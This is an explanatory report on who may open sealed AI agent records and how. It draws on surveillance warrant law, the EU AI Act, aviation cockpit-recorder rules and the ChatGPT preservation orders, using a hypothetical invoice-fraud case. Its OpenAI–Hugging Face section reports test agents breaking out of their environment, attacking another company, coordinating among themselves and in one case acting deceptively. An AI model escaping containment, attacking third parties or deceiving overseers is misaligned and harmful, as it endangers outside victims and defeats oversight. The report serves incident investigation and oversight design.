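*Prokuratuur* concerns state access to telecommunications data and puts no duty on a private vendor, but its test is still useful. The vendor's safety manager would fail it, because the manager directs the inquiry into the payment and works for a company that may have to pay for it. The joinery firm would also fail, because it wants its money back. An outside panel could pass, provided its members take no part in the investigation and the vendor can't remove them for an unwelcome decision. The Court required the same independence when it barred Belgium's passenger information unit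 from approving its own unmasking of names.

### Two decisions and an urgent route

Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* splits authorisation between two people, an arrangement known as the double lock. For most warrants to intercept communications, a government minister decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve the decision. The Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate as a court would in judicial review, checking whether they are lawful and reasonable rather than deciding afresh. The Commissioner must also review them carefully enough to meet the Act's privacy duties. A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide.

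In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first. A Judicial Commissioner must then decide whether to approve it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, so surveillance that starts on a Friday may run until Wednesday without a judge's approval. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and the minister cannot appeal. The Commissioner can also order the agency to destroy what it has collected or restrict how the agency uses it, but must first consider any arguments from the minister and the agency. The person under surveillance, who presumably doesn't know about it, has no right to have their arguments considered.

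IPCO reports that in 2024, Judicial Commissioners considered 6,095 applications for targeted warrants to intercept communications or to interfere with equipment such as phones and computers. They refused nine, or about one in 680. Across all the powers they review, they refused 13 applications and asked for clarification in 93 cases, most of which they approved after the applicants explained or revised their applications.

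So few refusals may mean that agencies prepare their applications carefully because a judge will read them, or that judges rarely disagree with ministers. Figures for communications data (such as who contacted whom and when) suggest that refusals are a poor measure of scrutiny. IPCO's officials decided 320,539 of these applications in 2024. They rejected only 65 but sent back 29,129, about 9%, for more work. A vendor that wants to know whether its authoriser makes any difference should count the requests that the authoriser narrowed or returned.

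The urgent route accounted for 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants (9%) and 565 of the 3,028 equipment warrants (19%). It depends on somebody remembering to seek judicial approval afterwards. In its report for 2018, IPCO recorded an urgent application for which nobody had done so because of an administrative oversight. A vendor's software can guard against this by ending emergency access and alerting the auditor if no decision arrives on time.

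Britain's three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. IPCO classed none as serious, a category that requires significant harm or prejudice to someone. MI5 made 113 of the errors while handling bulk personal datasets, large collections of information about mostly innocent people. Most of these were typing mistakes, and MI5 had begun to check more thoroughly the reasons staff recorded for their searches. The rise may therefore reflect better checking. But the authorities report most errors themselves, and the Agent X findings show that MI5's past assurances to IPCO were unreliable.

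IPCO is not fully independent either. It is both authoriser and auditor, because it approves warrants and inspects how agencies use them. The Home Secretary, one of the ministers who issue warrants, sets IPCO's budget, which fell by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025/26. IPCO has warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. A vendor could put the same pressure on a panel by cutting its fee, so the vendor should fix the fee for several years at a time.

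The budget suggests that outside approval costs roughly £50 per application, inspections included, based on the more than 300,000 applications that IPCO authorised in 2024. High volume and the use of officials instead of judges lowered the cost of most of these decisions, so a panel that handled a thousand requests a year would probably cost more per decision.

### What regulators may demand

The EU's AI Act lets regulators access some records without the consent of the vendor or the customer. In the Act, a "provider" develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" uses it at work.

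| Article | Main rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 19 | Providers keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Same dates |
| 21 | Providers give authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request | Same dates |
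| 26 | Deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months and cooperate with authorities | Same dates |
| 74 | Authorities get full access to documentation and training data for high-risk systems, and to source code if other checks fall short | 2 August 2026 |
| 78 | Authorities ask only for strictly necessary data, keep it confidential and delete it when they no longer need it | 2 August 2025 |

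The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until December 2027, an authority can therefore have powers of access under Article 74 while the provider has no duty under the Act to keep a log.

The logging duties probably wouldn't apply to the invoice agent even if the vendor sold it in the EU. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. Paying a timber supplier isn't one of these, though an agent that sorted job applications would be covered. Article 12 requires a log of events but doesn't expressly require reasoning text or the emails an agent has read, so a provider might comply with much less than a full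 agent record.

Sealing also makes it uncertain whether Articles 19 and 21 apply. They cover logs under the provider's control, and a vendor that has given most of the key shares to outsiders might argue that it controls only unreadable text. The vendor can avoid this dispute if its contracts require the key holders to help when a regulator makes a lawful request.

The European Union also used the Omnibus to strengthen the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole charge of any system whose provider also built the general-purpose model it runs on. It can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. A company that defies a binding order may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes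 of the Act.

Its power to order a company to retain data may be the most useful for agent records, because such an order pauses deletion before anyone has decided whether to read them.

The AI Office largely authorises its own requests. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an on-site inspection, the judge checks only that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive. The judge can't review whether the inspection is necessary or demand information from the Office's case file. A British Judicial Commissioner, by contrast, has to consider necessity every time. A company that thinks the Office's decision is unlawful must take it to the Court of Justice.

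### A model rule for the invoice run

The following rule combines parts of these systems. It covers tier 4, which holds the emails, the supplier file and the reasoning text. The people, companies and time limits are invented.

The vendor's safety manager and an approver named by the joinery firm normally both sign each request. If either refuses, fails to answer or has a stake in the result, the decision passes to one member of a three-person outside panel. The vendor, a law firm and a security company each hold one share of a 2-of-3 key, and the security company also keeps a copy of the encrypted archive.

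| Part of the rule | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | A payment to an account that differs from the supplier file, a written complaint from a customer, user or supplier, or a regulator's request. The vendor must then stop deleting the runs concerned |
| Standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to believe that the run caused or risked a loss and that the named items will help to explain it. The grounds must rest on facts that the authoriser can check without opening tier 4 |
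| Scope | One question, named runs and items, one named reader, and no other use of the contents |
| Notice | The customer and the user hear before the opening. Anyone whose message the reader opens hears within 30 days. The panel can delay notice by 14 days at a time if it would help someone to move money or destroy evidence |
| Appeal | The requester, the customer or the user has two working days to appeal to another panel member, who has two more to decide. The record stays closed meanwhile |
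| Deadline | The two signatories have one working day. The panel then has two |
| Resealing | Access ends after a day. The system deletes working copies and encrypts the opened items under new keys. The case file keeps only the passages that support the findings |

For the Northgate payment, the question would be where the agent got the new account number and whether it noticed the mismatch. The request would list the agent's reasoning text and the email with the new account number, but not the carpenter's email.

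The standard of proof has to be fairly low, because if the firm had to show that the vendor's software was probably at fault, it would need the evidence it was asking for. But the standard has to be higher than bare suspicion, which a rival timber merchant could also claim. The firm can point to the bank's confirmation and Northgate's old account number, both of which it already has.

If the signatories ignore a request and somebody appeals, the process takes at most seven working days. This delay is acceptable only because the engineer can pause the agent at once and open payment orders in an emergency. The panel should also have a Judicial Commissioner's power over emergency openings, so that it can order staff to destroy notes from an unjustified one.

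Resealing does nothing about a key that the reader has kept, so the reader should use a viewing program that never hands one over.

### Three hard requests

Suppose the joinery firm's owner suspects that the bookkeeper was working with the fraudster. The owner asks for the reasoning text and emails from all 240 runs that the bookkeeper started in the past year. In a small firm, the bookkeeper may also be the named approver, so an ordinary customer-approval scheme would notify the suspect. Under the rule, the request goes to the panel instead.

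The panel would refuse most of the request. The firm's administrator can already read the prompts and payment orders, and the prompt for the Northgate run didn't mention an account number. That counts slightly in the bookkeeper's favour, though the bookkeeper could still have had a part in sending the email. Software can check the other 239 runs for payments that didn't match the supplier file. If it finds one, the panel has grounds to open the reasoning text of two runs and to delay telling the bookkeeper for 14 days. The owner gets only those emails in the agent's copy that they could already open in the mail system.

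In another version, nobody suspects the bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper objects to the opening. During the same run, the agent had read a message from a union lawyer about the bookkeeper's dispute with the firm, and the reasoning text may quote it. The objection is serious because the opening could expose confidential legal advice. British law treats such advice separately for this reason, and in 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused three of 144 requests to keep it. Still, giving users a veto would be a mistake, since it would also protect a user who had caused the fraud and leave Northgate without an explanation.

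The panel could ask a lawyer with no part in the case to read the reasoning text first and remove any passage about the dispute. The safety reviewer would get the rest, on condition that only the findings about the payment reached the firm. This would take time and add a lawyer's fee. One more person would also read the passage that the bookkeeper wanted to keep private, so the bookkeeper should be able to choose between the lawyer and a full hearing before the panel.

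The last request is about the vendor itself. The firm has checked the fraudster's email in its own mailbox and seen that it came from an unfamiliar address. The vendor had promised to check senders automatically. The firm suspects that someone switched the check off, so it asks for the reasoning text, the scaffolding logs and the history of changes to the software.

The vendor's safety manager now has a stake in the outcome, so the panel decides whether to open the record, and an outside investigator reads it. The vendor can't block the opening by withholding its key share or the encrypted record, because the law firm and the security company have enough shares between them and the security company has a copy of the record. The vendor can still argue that the logs would show fraudsters how the sender check works for all 200 customers. The panel can address that concern by letting the investigator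 see the details and giving the firm only the findings.

For this to work, the scaffolding logs and change history need the same protection as tier 4. If they are stored only on the vendor's servers, the vendor could edit them before the investigator arrives, and the panel would be opening a sealed email to compare it with records that may have been altered. The vendor should send the security company an encrypted copy of both as the software writes them. Even then, the investigator may find no entry for the sender check, because the vendor's software writes the record and may never have logged the result. The change history should at least show when the logging stopped and which two people approved the change.

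## Opening records to incident investigators

An outside investigator's access depends on the terms of the appointment. A vendor can shape the findings without refusing any request if it picks the dates, supplies the records and edits the final report. AI developers and outside researchers have so far negotiated these terms case by case, and the most detailed public example comes from OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

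In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation as well as its findings.

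The parties agreed on 29 July that two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR would spend two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, which made six days in all. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes, or to trace the behaviour back to the models' training.

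OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts the investigators read came from 7 July, when the test runs began, or later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives 7–13 July as the whole window. The scope excluded related behaviour since May and further damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had publicly described.

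The investigators received a copy of the main message board that the agents had improvised, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning text. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could not run the main model, an unreleased prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their published report, except a general description of the scope and terms.

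### How the terms affected the findings

For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Transcripts chosen that way will be full of break-ins and can't show what the other agents were doing. The investigators noted this gap in their second draft. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some of the earlier ones.

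The investigators then checked whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it because many had small gaps. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about six percentage points, but it is much better evidence than the custodian's assurance. The check was possible only because the board and the transcripts recorded the same events separately.

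Nobody could have read all the transcripts, because most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read even a million-token transcript. Three people reading twelve hours a day would have finished four of that length in six days.

The investigators therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and pick out passages for them to check. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice its errors. For one early chart, it overlooked a large amount of data. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and once summarised a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

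GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but was not confident that it could detect such lying. METR also points out that the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would have been a useful check. Sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor would have created a new risk of leaks, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own machines.

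The ban on running the main model limited the investigation more. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to treat a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that the investigators could not restart the model from a chosen point in a transcript, as Anthropic's researchers did after their own incidents. They had to rely on what the model had written at the time. A seal on a model, like a seal on a record, needs to include a way for investigators to get access.

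The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

### Was it independent?

Critics argued online that OpenAI had chosen the period and the data, could cut what it disliked, and could leave METR out of the next investigation while taking credit for having invited outsiders. Some thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if they couldn't see the earlier records.

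The return visits answer part of this well. After the investigators complained about their data, OpenAI gave them about four times as many transcripts and raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If they had walked out after the first visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. In a statement Forlini quotes, METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

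The report also says at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI could therefore have hidden an important cut only if the investigators had misled their readers. But the statement doesn't show whether the investigators were barred from asking certain questions, because the report would contain no answers to those questions for OpenAI to remove.

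METR says it relies on good relations with AI developers and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Better redaction terms would not remove that pressure, because the developer would still decide whether there is an investigation at all.

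METR published its proposal for proper access on 28 July, the day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The table compares the proposal with what the investigators got.

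| METR's proposal in July | The investigation in August |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Software searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
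| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also suggested that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner, and the August work fits that description. The investigators had less access than METR thought necessary to find the root cause, and they didn't claim to have found it.

Besides relying on METR and Redwood, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Checking a company's work doesn't give advisers the right to publish a different view.

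### Evaluators who stay

Since then, two developers have begun to give outside evaluators access before an incident occurs. An evaluator who already works on site knows where the records are and can start reading them as soon as an incident comes to light. This access is also broader than the access given for an incident investigation, so it may include more customers' records.

The older practice was much more restrictive. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could use the model and see its raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post, which effectively gave the company a veto.

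In September, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators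 get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But those examiners get their powers from law, so a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR gets its powers from an agreement with the company it examines.

Two reviews that METR published on 5 November show why the wording of a redaction clause matters. For both, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. From METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and print a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't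 discuss. But readers can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, which matters because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The other review shows that a wide right to redact doesn't always suppress disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and Anthropic didn't redact that statement.

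On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and many past transcripts. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

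Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same restriction had applied to the August investigation, the investigators could have published almost nothing about the prototype behind 95% of the agents. The restriction may be tolerable in a review of routine tests, but it would be a serious defect in an incident agreement, because a developer's riskiest model may well be one it hasn't released.

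*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a six-person Apollo Research team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. The team may explain publicly what limits it worked under.

| Arrangement | Scope | Raw access | Redaction | Veto | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at OpenAI, June | One model | Model and its reasoning | Part of OpenAI's approval | Yes | METR, once approved |
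| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Seven questions, 18 days of events | About 1,300 transcripts | Any non-public information | None stated, but redaction could have a similar effect | The investigators, with a redaction statement |
| METR at Anthropic, reviews of 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Extensive internal data | Any non-public information | None stated, as above | METR, with a redaction statement |
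| METR at Anthropic, terms of 15 October | Risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's | Narrow preset categories | No | METR, which may criticise redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Internal alignment tests | Selected models and transcripts | Any non-public information | Over results on internal-only models | Transluce, with a list of refused requests |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Four areas of model subversion | Within agreed rules | Confidential information | None stated | Apollo, which may explain its limits |

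OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

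More access can expose customer data that investigators don't need, since most questions about a model's behaviour can be answered without reading a customer's email. An evaluator with a company laptop may come across customers' records in the course of other work, and Anthropic's redaction rule keeps that data out of the published report but doesn't stop the evaluator from seeing it. If the joinery firm's vendor took in a team of such evaluators, they would need their own place in the tier table and an entry in the access log for every opening.

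### The cockpit voice recorder

Some of OpenAI's critics wanted AI incident investigators to have the same access as US air accident investigators. Aviation is a good model because investigators hear all of a very private recording and almost nobody else hears any of it.

The cockpit voice recorder picks up the crew's speech and other sounds on the flight deck. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains international rules on its use in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The state that runs the investigation must not release cockpit recordings or transcripts for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones.

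An appendix to Annex 13 explains how to apply the test. If somebody wants the record for a court case or disciplinary proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that an important fact can't be established without it. The authority then considers factors such as why the record was made, how the requester would use it, whose interests would suffer, whether a summary would be enough, and whether the record points to gross negligence or a crime. Investigators may include relevant passages in their final report, but states must not release the audio itself to the public.

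Suppose an investigator has opened the records of the invoice run, and the joinery firm's insurer asks for the agent's reasoning text to help decide whether to pay the claim. If the insurer only needs to know which account received the money, the payment order proves it, so the request fails at the first step. If the policy excludes losses where the agent recognised a fraud and paid anyway, the reasoning text may be the only evidence. The investigator would have to weigh the insurer's need against the chance that vendors will stop keeping reasoning text if insurers can get it. A summary of the relevant lines might satisfy both the insurer and the vendors.

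In the United States, 49 U.S.C. 1114(c) bars the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, from publicly disclosing any part of a cockpit recording. But the NTSB must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, at a public hearing or, if there is none, when it releases most of its other factual reports.

Section 1154 bars litigants from using discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit demand evidence, to obtain the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript. A judge can make an exception after examining the material in private, but only if the party couldn't otherwise get a fair trial. The judge must then limit the material's use to that case and, if it becomes evidence, put it under a court seal. The section also bars parties from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

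Under these rules, pilots are recorded as they work, and in return the law makes it hard for newspapers and opposing lawyers to get the tape. Pilots then speak candidly and nobody has a strong reason to switch off the recorder, so investigators get the evidence they need and the public gets an explanation of the crash. METR's worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators is the same concern for future investigations that authorities are meant to weigh under Annex 13.

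### What agents lack

With agent records, the people who need the kind of protection pilots get are mostly those whose data the agent read. The vendor's case for secrecy is different, because its method of checking senders is both a trade secret and a likely cause of the fraud, whereas a crew's talk about their families rarely explains a crash. If investigators had to protect all confidential material the way they protect cockpit talk, they might have to leave out the explanation of the fraud.

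The NTSB doesn't need an airline's consent to take the flight recorder, and it can subpoena other evidence. METR and Redwood, by contrast, entered OpenAI's offices by invitation. European regulators have some powers to demand AI records, but none of the agreements in the table depended on those powers. Airlines must also report accidents, whereas METR's call for developers to log incidents systematically is still only a proposal.

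Aviation rules also specify which aircraft must carry a recorder, what it must record and how well it must survive a crash. No equivalent standard exists for agent records. The transcripts from OpenAI included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

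Air accident investigators can compare the recording with flight data, radar and the wreckage, but most evidence about an agent comes from one company's computers. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's own logs provided a second source, and Hugging Face's account of when it cut off access matched the transcripts. The joinery firm has its mailbox and bank statements, but victims of an agent will often have no records of their own to compare.

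A subpoena can make people testify and produce documents, but it can't make them helpful. OpenAI's researchers willingly explained how the company had built its datasets, and they might have said less with a lawyer beside them. Aviation partly avoids this problem by keeping safety reports out of damages claims. The US limits on cockpit recordings don't cover agent records, so an AI developer that helps an investigator also risks helping someone sue it.

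AI developers have therefore adopted only half of aviation's arrangement. Their agreements restrict what investigators may publish but do not require developers to invite investigators after the next incident. Until a law requires this, the nearest substitute is a contract, signed before an incident, that does.

### A checklist for an access agreement

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer. This approach suits the joinery firm's case well because the firm's vendor had claimed to check every sender.

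The vendor, its customers and the outside panel could agree on the following terms in advance. The time limits are invented.

1. **Preservation.** The vendor stops deleting the relevant records as soon as anyone reports an incident, before the parties discuss who may read them. Aviation shows the cost of delay. When an Alaska Airlines jet lost a door plug in January 2024 and landed safely, nobody stopped the cockpit recorder in time, and it taped over the event.
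2. **Questions and dates.** The investigator sets both and can extend them if the evidence leads elsewhere. The vendor can object to the panel, which decides within two working days.
3. **Completeness.** The vendor explains how it searched for records and what it left out. The investigator draws a random sample from a separate source, such as the bank's list of payments, and traces each item to a run.
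4. **The model.** The vendor keeps a working copy of the exact model and software involved. If the model is dangerous, the investigator runs it in an isolated environment on the vendor's premises.
5. **Tools for reading.** The investigator chooses the software and can use a model from another developer on the vendor's machines. People check a random share of its conclusions against the original text.
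6. **Private content.** The investigator opens named items through the tiers, and the access log covers both people and software. The investigator removes anything that identifies a customer or a third party from the published report, unless that person agrees.
7. **Staff.** Employees may speak to the investigator without a manager present, and the vendor may not punish them for it.
8. **Redaction.** The vendor can ask for cuts only in categories listed in the contract, within ten working days. The report marks each gap with its category, and the panel receives the full text and settles disputes.
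9. **Publication.** The vendor can correct facts but can't approve conclusions. The investigator publishes by a fixed date, lists every refused request, and may discuss any model involved, released or not.
10. **Independence.** The panel, not the vendor, appoints the investigator. The fee and the cost of computing come from a fund that all customers pay into, and the investigator can't take other work from the vendor for a year afterwards.
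11. **Later use.** The investigator returns or destroys copies when the case closes. Nobody may use them for marketing, training a model or disciplining staff over unrelated matters.

The tenth term would be the hardest to get a vendor to accept, but it would also do the most to reduce the pressure METR described. The eleventh binds only those who sign the contract, so if Northgate sues the joinery firm over its unpaid invoice, a judge could still order the record opened.

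## Opening records to courts and police

Suppose Northgate sues the joinery firm in a US federal court and asks for the record of the invoice run. If the judge grants the request, a newspaper may report that the judge "unsealed" the record, a word that can refer to several legal steps.

| Step | What happens | Who can read the record afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation | The custodian stops deleting it | Nobody new |
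| Production | The custodian gives a copy to the other side | The other side's lawyers and experts, within limits the judge sets |
| Filing under a court seal | A party puts it before the judge, out of public view | The judge, court staff and those lawyers |
| Publication | The court puts it in the public file | Anyone |

To get a record produced, Northgate must show that it is relevant and that the request is proportionate. Once a party files the record with the court, the burden of justification shifts to whoever wants to keep it secret, because the public can normally read the documents on which judges base their decisions.

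### Why encryption doesn't stop an order

A court seal is unrelated to encryption, and a technical seal doesn't prevent any of the four steps. US rules require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Control usually includes documents the party has a right to obtain from someone else.

In the invoice case, the vendor, a law firm and a security company each hold one share of a 2-of-3 key. If the vendor's contracts entitle it to the other holders' help, a judge will probably treat the readable text as under the vendor's control. If they don't, Northgate can ask the court to subpoena any two holders. A holder who refuses risks a fine or jail for contempt. US companies have no right to refuse on the grounds of self-incrimination, though individuals can sometimes refuse to reveal a password for that reason.

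Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, authorities with the proper permission can require anyone who has a key to protected information to make it readable. Refusing is a crime that normally carries up to two years in prison.

Key holders can still influence how much a court order opens. In 2013, the FBI wanted data about one customer of Lavabit, a small American email service. A judge ordered the owner to hand over encryption keys that protected every customer, and the owner gave them up and closed the service. Key holders in a threshold scheme can instead offer to help the court decrypt only the entries named in the order, while keeping their shares.

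### An order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other newspapers brought similar cases. The newspapers allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them. They wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations to find out how often this happens, but OpenAI was deleting some of them.

In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI hadn't said whether it would. *Order* (Wang, 2025) then directed the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from that point on, even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order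 in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

OpenAI told users that it stored these chats in a separate, secure system and would use them only to meet legal obligations. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or developers with zero-retention agreements.

On 9 October 2025, Wang ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve ChatGPT data. In *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, as well as data from accounts the Times had flagged.

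A custodian with a sealed archive would have to preserve the keys too, since destroying a monthly key effectively deletes that month's records. Separate keys for each customer and month allow a narrower order, because the vendor can keep the joinery firm's key for the month of the fraud and let the other 199 customers' keys expire.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI stores older chats in compressed form and said it could not search them without first decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and settled for 20 million. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary and deleted chats. The sample therefore excluded most of what the preservation order had saved.

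OpenAI began removing names and other identifying details, but then refused to hand over the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to do so.

OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to overturn the order. It argued that a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status stays private even after the person's name is removed, and that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It added that the court had protected the Times' own chats with OpenAI's models. OpenAI offered to search the sample for the newspapers' content instead. The newspapers estimated that 0.001 to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in that way, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

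News Plaintiffs (2025), the newspapers' letter to the court, dismissed this concern for privacy as a pretext. Wang had a better reason for ordering the full sample, which was that even conversations unrelated to news are evidence on OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair partly because people use ChatGPT for so many other things. A custodian that relies on its whole archive as a defence will have trouble arguing that most of it is irrelevant.

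Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the judge rejected both the privacy objection and the proposed search. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the decision relied on three safeguards: the reduction to a sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order.

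### Attorneys' eyes only

A protective order limits who may read the evidence the parties exchange and how they may use it. It often has tiers like the following, applied here to the invoice run.

| Label | Who may read it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential | Lawyers, experts, and employees of the other side who need it for the case | The payment order |
| Attorneys' eyes only | The other side's outside lawyers and approved experts, but not the other side itself | What the joinery firm pays Northgate's competitors |
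| Secure review | Named people, on a computer without internet access, with strict limits on printing | The code that checks senders |

The side that produces a document normally chooses its confidentiality label, and the other side can ask the judge to lower it. Companies therefore tend to choose too high a label, which makes it harder for lawyers to advise clients, who may not see the evidence.

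The labels work well for trade secrets, because the main danger is that a competitor will see them. They protect the carpenter less, because he may not want a dozen lawyers to read about his operation either. His email should stay out of the production unless it is relevant to the payment.

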